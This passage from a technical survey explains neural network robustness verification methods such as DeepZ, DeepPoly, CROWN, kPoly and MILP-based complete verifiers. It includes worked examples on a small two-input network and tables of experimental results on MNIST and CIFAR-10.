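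AI2 treats a ReLU like an if-statement. It splits the current set into a part where the neuron's input is negative and a part where it is not, sets the neuron to 0 in the first part, and joins the two parts again. Joining works poorly with zonotopes because the union of two zonotopes is rarely a zonotope. AI2 has to find a larger zonotope that encloses both, which takes time and adds values that were in neither part. It can also keep several zonotopes instead of merging them all, and it proved stronger robustness properties with this option.

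AI2 proved robustness properties of convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons and fully connected networks with 1,800. On networks with at least 1,200 neurons, it finished within a few minutes, while Reluplex took hours on the same properties. AI2 proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes.

### Zonotopes and DeepZ

A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a central value plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Several neurons can share a symbol, which records that they depend on the same input.

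The small network from the first section shows the benefit. Its inputs were x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5, so x = 5 + e₁ and y = 3 + 2e₂. The two hidden neurons are then

2x + 3y = 19 + 2e₁ + 6e₂ and x + y = 8 + e₁ + 2e₂.

Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Their difference is 11 + e₁ + 4e₂, which has an exact range of [6, 16], whereas interval arithmetic gave [0, 22].

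Weighted sums therefore cost a zonotope no precision. Unstable ReLUs do, and AI2's general-purpose join handled them badly. Singh, Gehr and colleagues replaced it in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), which introduced the verifier DeepZ. For a ReLU with input x between l and u, DeepZ encloses the graph in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two sloping ones. The output becomes

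y = λx + μ + μe, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)),

where e is a new noise symbol that stands for the error. The upper sloping side is the same line as the top of the triangle relaxation, and the lower one runs parallel to it through the origin. Among parallelograms of this kind it has the smallest area, −lu, which is still twice the area of the triangle. It also allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

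On a convolutional MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved 97% of the instances at ε = 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. On fully connected ReLU networks it has exactly the same precision as Fast-Lin, another verifier from 2018, though the two work quite differently.

### DeepPoly's four bounds

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, drops the requirement that the upper and lower sides be parallel. It treats each neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU as separate variables. For each variable, it stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of earlier variables, along with constant lower and upper bounds l and u.

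For a weighted sum, both expressions are simply the sum itself. For a stable ReLU, both are the input or both are 0. Only an unstable ReLU needs an approximation. Its upper bound is the top of the triangle,

y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For the lower bound the triangle has two lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and DeepPoly keeps only one. It picks the line that leaves the smaller area between the lower and the upper bound:

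- With y ≥ 0 the area is u(u − l)/2.
- With y ≥ x the area is −l(u − l)/2.

DeepPoly uses the lower bound y ≥ 0 if u ≤ −l, and y ≥ x otherwise. For an input between −1 and 4, the area between the upper and lower bounds is 10 with y ≥ 0 but only 2.5 with y ≥ x. The neuron is active over most of that range, so y = x is nearly right.

| Range of the input | Triangle | DeepPoly | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|
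| −2 to 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 to 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's, and the two are equal only when u = −l. The rule is a heuristic because it is applied to one neuron at a time, without accounting for what later layers do with the output, so the smaller area does not always give the better final bound. Any lower bound y ≥ λx with λ between 0 and 1 would be sound.

When DeepPoly chooses y ≥ x, it also sets the neuron's numerical lower bound to l, a negative number, although the ReLU's true minimum is 0. It does this because the method relies on the numerical bounds containing every value the linear bounds allow, and y ≥ x allows negative values.

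### A worked example

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The table lists every variable with the bounds DeepPoly finds.

| Variable | Definition | Linear bounds | Numerical bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | x₁ + x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ | x₁ − x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ | ReLU(x₃) | 0 ≤ x₅ ≤ ½x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₆ | ReLU(x₄) | 0 ≤ x₆ ≤ ½x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] |
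| x₇ | x₅ + x₆ | exact | [0, 3] |
| x₈ | x₅ − x₆ | exact | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ | ReLU(x₇) | x₉ = x₇ | [0, 3] |
| x₁₀ | ReLU(x₈) | 0 ≤ x₁₀ ≤ ½x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ (first output) | x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | exact | [1, 5.5] |
| x₁₂ (second output) | x₁₀ | exact | [0, 2] |

For x₇, interval arithmetic adds the upper bounds of x₅ and x₆, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. But x₅ reaches 2 only if x₁ = x₂ = 1, and x₆ reaches 2 only if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so x₅ and x₆ cannot both be 2 at once.

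DeepPoly delays the use of numbers. It replaces x₅ and x₆ by their linear upper bounds, then x₃ and x₄ by their definitions, and inserts the ranges of the inputs only at the end:

x₇ = x₅ + x₆
 ≤ (½x₃ + 1) + (½x₄ + 1)
 = ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2
 = x₁ + 2
 ≤ 3.

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel, which they could not do if DeepPoly had inserted numbers earlier. This procedure is called back-substitution. In general, for an upper bound, DeepPoly replaces each variable with a positive coefficient by its upper expression and each variable with a negative coefficient by its lower expression. For a lower bound, it does the opposite.

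The bound of 3 is better than 4 but still not exact. The true maximum of x₇ is 2, which it reaches when x₁ = 1, because the sum is then (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2 for every x₂.

DeepZ's rule also gives an upper bound of 3 for x₇, because the shared noise symbol for x₂ cancels in the same way. But its lower bound is −1, because each parallelogram allows negative outputs. DeepZ would therefore treat the next ReLU, x₉, as unstable and approximate it, while DeepPoly's lower bound of 0 shows that it is stable.

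### Proving that one output exceeds the other

The goal is to prove that x₁₁ is greater than x₁₂ for all inputs in the region, so that the network always chooses the first label. The numerical bounds are not enough to prove this, because they allow x₁₁ to be as low as 1 and x₁₂ to be as high as 2, which only guarantees that x₁₁ − x₁₂ ≥ −1.

DeepPoly instead adds one more variable to the network, x₁₃ = x₁₁ − x₁₂, and bounds it by back-substitution:

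x₁₃ = (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀ = x₉ + 1 = x₇ + 1 = x₅ + x₆ + 1 ≥ 1.

The uncertain variable x₁₀ cancels out because it contributes equally to both outputs. The difference is always at least 1, which proves the property. In a classifier with more labels, DeepPoly forms one such difference for each rival label and needs a positive lower bound on each.

### Why only one lower bound, and what the analysis costs

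DeepPoly discards one of the triangle's two lower lines because keeping both would make the number of bounds grow exponentially during back-substitution. If x₅ and x₆ each kept two lower bounds, substituting them into x₇ = x₅ + x₆ would give four lower bounds for x₇. A neuron that adds p unstable ReLUs with positive weights would get 2ᵖ lower bounds, or about 10³⁰ when p = 100. DeepPoly keeps one lower and one upper expression per variable, so n variables have 2n expressions in total.

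Back-substitution takes the most computation. In a network with L layers of at most n variables each, moving an expression back through one layer takes up to n² multiplications, so bounding a single variable takes on the order of n²L, and bounding all nL variables takes at most n³L². The ReLU step takes constant time because it uses only the stored numbers l and u. Variables in the same layer do not depend on each other, so a computer can process them in parallel. Stopping the substitution some layers back and inserting numerical bounds there also saves time, but it makes the results less precise.

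### CROWN

A different group reached the same bounds without abstract interpretation. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a method for finding how far an input can move before its label might change. CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines and combines them into linear bounds on the whole network. Fast-Lin is the special case in which the two lines are parallel. CROWN lets their slopes differ and chooses them separately for each neuron, as DeepPoly does. It also covers functions such as tanh and sigmoid.

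Salman, Yang and colleagues showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly all approximately solve the same relaxed optimisation problem by substituting linear bounds layer by layer. Wong and Kolter had derived another method from the dual of a linear program, an equivalent problem in which the constraints become variables. This method becomes CROWN if it uses CROWN's choice of slopes. Later researchers treat DeepPoly and CROWN as equally precise.

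### DeepPoly's evaluation

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They left out images that the network misclassified, so the percentages refer to the rest. They trained the large convolutional networks with DiffAI, which makes networks easier to verify by including over-approximations in the training.

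| Network and hidden units | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | Average time, DeepZ and DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | DeepPoly up to 4 times faster |
| MNIST, fully connected, 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% | DeepPoly up to 2.5 times faster |
| MNIST, sigmoid units, 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | at most 35 s and 15 s |
| MNIST, tanh units, 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | at most 35 s and 15 s |
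| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s and 50 s |
| same network | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s and 61 s |
| same network | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s and 88 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s and 400 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% | DeepPoly up to 7 times faster |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% | DeepPoly up to 4.5 times faster |
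| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s and 322 s |
| same network | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s and 331 s |

DeepPoly was faster and clearly more precise than DeepZ on fully connected networks. It was slower on convolutional networks, in some cases by a factor of ten, because each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others and DeepZ's implementation exploits this sparsity better. Its gain in precision on these networks was also small, and DeepZ proved slightly more at ε = 0.2, which fits with the area rule being only a heuristic.

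On two fully connected MNIST networks, DeepPoly left fewer ReLUs unstable than DeepZ at every ε tested, so its bounds are useful to a complete solver in the second stage even on instances that DeepPoly failed to prove.

Singh and colleagues also used splitting with DeepPoly to prove that an MNIST network still recognises a particular 3 after a change of up to 0.001 per pixel and a rotation by any angle between −45 and 65 degrees. DeepPoly failed on a single box containing all the rotated images because the box was far too large. It succeeded after they divided the range of angles into 220 half-degree parts, and each part into 300 smaller steps to obtain tight pixel ranges. The proof took about eight minutes.

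### The convex relaxation barrier

The evaluation of DeepPoly does not report how many of the unproved instances were false. If most were false, few were left to prove, but if most were true, a better choice of lines might prove more of them.

Salman and colleagues addressed both questions. Every method in DeepPoly's family replaces each ReLU with a convex region around its graph, and the smallest such region is the triangle. No method in the family can therefore do better than using the full triangle for every ReLU and exactly solving the linear programs for the final margin and for the bounds l and u of every earlier neuron. Salman and colleagues also proved that the dual problem has the same optimum, so switching to it does not help.

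Computing this optimum is impractical for routine use, but they did it once as an experiment, spending more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. For comparison, they ran Wong and Kolter's fast method, PGD attacks, and the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour limit. The table gives the results for networks with just two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as percentages of the MNIST test images. The last column is the share of images for which neither PGD nor the complete verifier found a counterexample.

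| Training and ε | Proved by the fast method | Proved by the optimal relaxation | Proved by the complete verifier | Possibly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| Normal, 0.03 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| On PGD attacks, 0.05 | 66.9 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 93.9 |
| On PGD attacks, 0.1 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 83.8 |
| On Wong and Kolter's bounds, 0.1 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 |

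In the fourth row, the optimal relaxation proves about 10 percentage points more of the images robust than the fast method does, and the complete verifier proves another 27 points. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove those last 27 points, whatever lines it uses. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

A second experiment used ten images per dataset to measure the largest ε for which each method could prove robustness. For MNIST networks trained normally or on attacks, the smallest change that attacks found to fool the network was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the ε that the relaxations could certify. The true threshold lies between the two, so part of this gap may come from weak attacks.

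The last row of the table shows a way around the barrier. If training rewards tight bounds, as Wong and Kolter's does, the relaxation misses very little. However, such networks are often less accurate. At ε = 0.3, the network trained this way misclassified 39% of the unmodified test images. The barrier remains for networks trained without verification in mind.

### Relaxing several ReLUs jointly

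The two-input network shows where the loss comes from. Using the triangle for x₅ and x₆ does not improve DeepPoly's bound of x₇ ≤ 3, even if one solves the linear program exactly. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 both x₃ and x₄ equal 1, and the triangles allow x₅ = x₆ = 1.5, although the true values are 1. The combined upper bound is

x₅ + x₆ ≤ ½x₃ + ½x₄ + 2,

and it has to hold for every x₃ and x₄ between −2 and 2, including x₃ = x₄ = 2, where the left side is 4. But the network can never reach that point. Since x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, the sum of the two is at most 2. The pairs (x₃, x₄) that really occur form a diamond inside the square.

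On the diamond, a stronger inequality holds:

x₅ + x₆ ≤ ½x₃ + ½x₄ + 1.

The constraint holds in every phase because it reduces to a side of the diamond. It becomes x₃ + x₄ ≤ 2 when both ReLUs are active, x₃ − x₄ ≤ 2 when only the first is, x₄ − x₃ ≤ 2 when only the second is, and x₃ + x₄ ≥ −2 when neither is. Replacing x₃ and x₄ by their definitions gives x₇ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, the exact maximum.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues automated this with the verifier kPoly in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). kPoly sorts the unstable ReLUs of a layer into groups of k and uses DeepPoly to bound sums and differences of the inputs in each group, which yields 3ᵏ − 1 constraints. It computes the region of possible inputs and outputs for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of phases, then finds the smallest convex set that contains all these regions. A linear programming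 solver uses the resulting constraints to tighten the bounds or prove the property. The computation grows so quickly with k that kPoly does this directly only for groups of two or three ReLUs. It approximates a group of five by combining the results for all its subgroups of three.

On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, increasing k from 1 to 3 reduced the volume of the box around the possible outputs from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ to 3.0 × 10⁵, a factor of more than a billion. Because the box has ten dimensions, this means each side became about eight times shorter on average.

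The main comparison with DeepPoly used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, again excluding misclassified images, and ε values chosen to be difficult.

| Network | ε | DeepPoly proved | kPoly proved | Average time, DeepPoly and kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 16.7% | 45.9% | 0.3 s and 307 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 19.2% | 39.0% | 0.4 s and 171 s |
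| MNIST, 6 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 30.0% | 59.1% | 0.5 s and 187 s |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 27.3% | 53.3% | 0.9 s and 464 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3,604 units | 0.12 | 16.1% | 35.4% | 3 s and 477 s |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 76.5% | 79.2% | 21 s and 40 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4,852 units | 2/255 | 57.0% | 63.3% | 4 s and 86 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 units | 2/255 | 66.7% | 72.7% | 43 s and 346 s |
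| CIFAR-10, residual, 107,496 units | 8/255 | 83.8% | 84.5% | 12 s and 91 s |

(DeepPoly's 76.5% on the larger convolutional MNIST network is much higher than the 43% in its original evaluation, for the same architecture, ε and training method. The two papers probably used different trained weights.)

On the first five networks, which were not trained to resist attacks, kPoly proved roughly twice as many instances as DeepPoly but took hundreds of times as long. On the others, DeepPoly proved nearly as many as kPoly. Some of the gain came not from joint relaxation but from encoding one layer of the fully connected networks exactly, with mixed-integer constraints. A cleaner test changed only the relaxation, on 100 instances of the smaller convolutional MNIST network. kPoly proved 20 of them with separate triangles, in 9 seconds on average, and 35 with joint constraints.

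Later work tried to get the same benefit with less computation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still handles one ReLU at a time, but relates its output to the individual inputs of the weighted sum instead of to the sum alone. In the two-input network, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least −1. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two bounds gives x₇ ≤ 2, again the exact maximum. A fast propagation method using inequalities of this kind proved more than the best possible method that relies on the triangle.

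PRIMA, by Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), approximates the joint convex sets instead of computing them exactly and works with any activation function. Compared with earlier verifiers, it proved robustness for up to 14% more images on ReLU networks, 30% more on sigmoid networks and 34% more on tanh networks. To reduce the computation that joint relaxation requires, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes applying it to only a small number of neurons. It selects them with the rules that branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since those rules are already designed to find neurons whose separate relaxation is too loose.

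Boxes lose even more precision when X is a ball, as it is in robustness questions that limit the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change in each pixel. The corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, a factor of 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by describing the inputs to each layer with a tilted ellipsoid as well as a box. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised the share of images proved robust by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods.

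### The universal barrier

Joint relaxation gave the exact answer for the two-input network, but Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that using larger groups would not eventually give exact answers for every network. The current version of their paper includes proofs checked in the formal language Lean.

Their example again has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

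u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) lead to the pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) for (u₁, u₂). The point halfway between these pairs is (1, 1), but no input leads to it, because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the output is 1. Any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain (1, 1), where the output is 0. A verifier that describes the first layer by a convex set and then moves on to the next layer therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it relaxes all the neurons in each layer jointly and perfectly. Multiplying the output by a large number makes the error as large as one likes.

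Relaxing several consecutive layers jointly does not remove the problem either. Mao and colleagues consider a relaxation that covers any fixed fraction of the layers, such as 99%, and add layers that pass their values on unchanged. With enough added layers, no jointly relaxed group contains both the part of the network that produces the non-convex set and the part that is sensitive to it. Only relaxing the entire network at once is exact in general, and computing that relaxation is as hard as the original problem.

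They also found that joint relaxation can give exact bounds where separate relaxations cannot. The maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 for this, though the true maximum is 1, and earlier work had shown that separate relaxations would not give exact bounds on any other ReLU network for the same function. A joint relaxation that takes both numbers into account gives exactly 1. For every continuous function made of linear pieces, there is some network on which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. But their construction uses the exact bounds to build that network, so it can't be used to find them.

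The practical remedy is to split the input region. If every piece stays convex through each layer, the joint relaxation is exact on every piece, and the smallest and largest values across the pieces are the true bounds. In the worst case, this needs no more pieces than splitting with separate relaxations, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer than branch and bound with DeepPoly. Mao and colleagues conclude that a complete verifier should use convex relaxation only as a subroutine of a search.

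## 2018 to 2019: complete solvers on the cases left unknown

Every fast over-approximation leaves some true properties unproved, and a complete solver working alone spends time on instances that a fast analysis could have settled. In 2018 and 2019, several groups built verifiers that run a fast analysis first and then use a complete solver on the cases it leaves unknown, usually starting from the bounds the analysis computed.

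### Three questions about one network

The two-input network from the previous section shows how the two stages divide the work. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the hidden sums are x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂, and x₇ = ReLU(x₃) + ReLU(x₄). Singh and colleagues used DeepPoly to obtain an upper bound of 3 for x₇, but the true maximum is 2.

| Question | DeepPoly | Complete solver |
|---|---|---|
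| Is x₇ always at most 3.5? | proved | not needed |
| Is x₇ always at most 2.5? | unknown | proved |
| Is x₇ always at most 1.5? | unknown | refuted |

DeepPoly proves the first property because its bound of 3 is less than 3.5. The bound is too high to prove either of the other two, so DeepPoly cannot distinguish the true one from the false one.

A complete solver proves that x₇ is at most 2.5 by splitting on the phases of the ReLUs:

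- If x₃ is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0, so x₇ = ReLU(x₄), which is at most 2.
- If x₃ and x₄ are both positive, x₇ = x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- If x₃ is positive and x₄ is negative, x₇ = x₃, which is at most 2.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of phases, but three cases are enough here because the first one covers both phases of the second ReLU.

The same search refutes the claim that x₇ is at most 1.5. When both sums are positive, x₇ equals 2x₁, which reaches 2 at x₁ = 1. The input (1, 0) belongs to this case, and running the network on it gives 1 + 1 = 2, so it is a counterexample.

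### One binary variable for each unstable ReLU

Most of the combined verifiers of this period used mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) for the second stage. A MILP solver optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with the extra condition that some of the variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues describe an unstable unit y = ReLU(x), whose input lies between l and u, by a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 and four inequalities:

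- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly, with a indicating the phase, and a stable unit needs no such variable.

To verify robustness, one adds the layers' linear equations, the pixel limits and the condition that some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. Any solution is a counterexample, as with an SMT formula.

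A MILP solver starts by letting each binary variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The inequalities then describe exactly the triangle relaxation that Planet uses, so the linear program for the two-input network again gives a bound of 3 for x₇. It reaches this bound, for example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where both binary variables equal 0.75.

Since 0.75 is not a permitted value, the solver branches. Setting the first variable to 0 lowers the maximum to 2. Setting it to 1 leaves the maximum at 3, because at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the second triangle still allows an output of 1 for an input of 0. The solver then branches on the second variable and gets a maximum of 2 both times. It has solved five linear programs, and the three at which it stopped are the three cases above.

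### What the solver gains from the first stage

Besides removing the instances it can prove, the first stage supplies bounds that help with the rest in two ways.

In the full two-input network, DeepPoly leaves three ReLUs unstable and DeepZ leaves four. A MILP for the whole network needs one binary variable for each unstable ReLU, so using DeepPoly's bounds instead of DeepZ's reduces the number of combinations of binary values from 16 to 8.

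The bounds l and u also tighten the constraints for the units that stay unstable, because they appear as coefficients in the inequalities. Some earlier MILP verifiers replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For an input between −1 and 4, this widens the range to −4 to 4. Until the solver fixes the phase, the relaxation allows an output of up to 2 for an input of 0, compared with 0.8 under the original bounds.

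SMT solvers also benefit from bounds computed beforehand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, passed bounds from abstract interpretation to Reluplex, so it never has to split on units that the bounds show to be stable. Reluplex remains complete because the cases it skips cannot occur.

### When two stages take less time than one

The first stage takes time on every instance, including those it fails to settle. Suppose it takes c seconds per instance and settles a share p of them. Let s be the solver's average time on the instances that the first stage can settle, h its average time on the others, and h′ its average time on those others when it has the first stage's bounds. The average times per instance are then

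solver alone: p·s + (1 − p)·h
both stages: c + (1 − p)·h′.

Two stages are faster if c is less than p·s + (1 − p)(h − h′). The first term is the solver time saved on settled instances, and the second is the solver time that better bounds save on the rest.

For example, on 100 instances, the first stage might take 1 second each and settle 70, and the solver might then take 100 seconds for each of the other 30.

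| Assumption | Solver alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| The solver would also need 100 s for each of the 70 | 10,000 s | 3,100 s |
| The solver would need only 2 s for each of the 70 | 3,140 s | 3,100 s |
| The same, but the first stage takes 5 s per instance | 3,140 s | 3,500 s |
| 2 s for each of the 70, and the first stage's bounds halve the solver's time on the 30 | 3,140 s | 1,600 s |

In the first row, the two-stage procedure is more than three times as fast. In the second, the first stage again settles 70% of the instances but saves almost no time, because the solver would also have settled them quickly. In the third, the two-stage procedure is slower. The share of instances settled by the first stage is therefore a poor guide to the time saved unless one also knows how long the solver would have taken on them.

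Some evidence suggests that instances easy for one stage are often easy for the other. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that the MILP solver settled over 95% of the images without branching. For such networks, the benefit of using two stages has to come mainly from computing good bounds quickly.

The correlation is not perfect, though. The MILP solver spent a total of 124 hours without a result on the 372 MNIST images from the first section that only an incomplete verifier had proved robust. In cases like this, running the incomplete verifier first saves time and produces more answers.

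Newer verifiers still divide the work this way. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks that may change a few pixels by any amount. An attacker can choose five pixels of an MNIST image in about 2.4 × 10¹² ways. FocusBranch bounds large groups of these choices together with linear relaxations and splits a group only if the bound is inconclusive. It calls a MILP solver only if the bound is still inconclusive for a single choice of pixels. For five-pixel changes, it proved 87.2% of the instances on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier verifier.

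### Progressively tighter bounds

Tight bounds save solving time but take time to compute. Tjeng and colleagues therefore combined interval arithmetic with linear programming in a scheme they call progressive bounds tightening, which relies on the fact that a stable ReLU does not need precise bounds. If the verifier knows that a unit's input is at most −1, it gains nothing by learning that it is at most −3. For each unit, the scheme works as follows:

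1. Compute an upper bound with interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or less, stop, because the unit is inactive.
2. Compute a lower bound in the same way. If it is 0 or more, stop, because the unit is active.
3. Otherwise, repeat both steps with linear programming.
4. If the unit still appears unstable, give it a binary variable and use the best bounds found.

In the first layer, the verifier uses only interval arithmetic, which is exact there. It also drops a label from the problem if the label's highest possible score is below another label's lowest possible score, because that label can never have the highest score.

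The researchers removed parts of the design one at a time to see which mattered, and tested each version on the network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. The times are averages per image, and the subproblems are the linear programs that the MILP solver worked through.

| Version | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
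| Linear programming for every bound | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds that hold for all images, not just those near x₀ | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| −M and M in place of l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

(The third row leaves out 3,593 seconds spent once on computing the reusable bounds.)

The full verifier spent 98% of its time computing bounds rather than solving the exact problem. When the bounds ignored the small region around the image, solving took about 700 times as long. Progressive tightening cut the total time roughly in half without making the exact problem harder.

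The main experiment covered the complete test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. The next table shows the percentage of all test images that each of two approaches left unknown. The "before" column combines PGD attacks with the best earlier result from an incomplete verifier, and the "after" column gives the result of the MILP verifier. "Wong–Kolter" means that the network was trained to have tight bounds under Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

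| Network and ReLUs | Training | ε | Open before | Open after | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, 4,804 | Wong–Kolter | 0.1 | 1.71% | 0% | 3.5 s |
| same architecture | Wong–Kolter | 0.2 | 7.96% | 0% | 7.3 s |
| same architecture | Wong–Kolter | 0.3 | 12.33% | 0% | 5.1 s |
| same architecture | Wong–Kolter | 0.4 | 23.27% | 0% | 5.1 s |
| same architecture | PGD attacks | 0.1 | – | 3.00% | 136 s |
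| MNIST, convolutional, 48,064 | Wong–Kolter | 0.1 | 1.83% | 0.01% | 46 s |
| same architecture | Wong–Kolter | 0.3 | 22.28% | 0.07% | 99 s |
| MNIST, fully connected, 400 | PGD attacks | 0.1 | 6.38% | 0% | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, fully connected, 500 | semidefinite relaxation | 0.1 | 23.26% | 16.45% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6,244 | Wong–Kolter | 2/255 | 5.36% | 0.36% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, 107,496 | Wong–Kolter | 8/255 | 2.00% | 0.31% | 15 s |

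The verifier settled every image in five of the eleven rows, which gave the first exact figures for how many MNIST images a classifier labels robustly under changes of this kind. No complete verifier had previously handled a network close to the size of the residual network.

However, training had made most of these networks easy to verify. The residual network also misclassified 73% of the unmodified images, which left few images to prove robust. The hardest network in the table has only 500 ReLUs, but on average about 298 of them were unstable, and the verifier could not rule out any rival label in advance.

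Average times hide large differences between images. For the convolutional network trained on PGD attacks, at least half the images needed no branching, but 5% needed more than 3,500 subproblems and one needed 50,360.

The results also depend on the solver and on the network's weights. On the network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1, Gurobi settled every image, while the free solvers Cbc and GLPK left about 0.5% and 4% undecided, respectively. The researchers also set the smallest 80% of the first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of the second-layer weights in the 500-ReLU network to zero. The share of timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, while the error on unmodified images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

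### Neurify's check-and-refine loop

Neurify, which Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, does not hand the open instances to a MILP solver. It improves its own over-approximation step by step, using ordinary linear programs:

1. Compute linear lower and upper bounds on the outputs in terms of the inputs. For each unstable ReLU, use two parallel lines, as DeepZ does.
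2. Ask a linear programming solver whether any input in the region violates the property according to these bounds. If none does, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise the solver returns such an input. Run the real network on it. If the network violates the property, the input is a counterexample.
4. If it does not, the violation was an artefact of the approximation. Choose an unstable ReLU, split the problem into its active and inactive cases, and return to step 2 for each.

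Neurify prefers to split on the ReLU whose input has the greatest influence on the output, measured by a gradient.

In the two-input network, the linear upper bound on x₇ is x₁ + 2, which is largest at x₁ = 1. Neurify therefore tries an input with x₁ = 1, where the network outputs 2. This doesn't settle the question about 2.5, so Neurify has to split. For the question about 1.5, the input is a real counterexample and Neurify finishes without splitting, whereas Planet would first have had to fix both phases.

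The method can handle networks with many inputs. Wang and colleagues applied it to Android malware detectors with 545,334 inputs to check whether adding permissions to a malicious app could make it look harmless. They also tested a network for self-driving cars, checking that the steering direction changes by less than 30 degrees. The time limit was one hour per instance.

| Network | ReLUs | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
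|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 141 | 37 | 0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 48 | 267 | 233 | 0 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 271 | 194 | 35 (7.0%) |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,024 | 322 | 41 | 137 (27.4%) |
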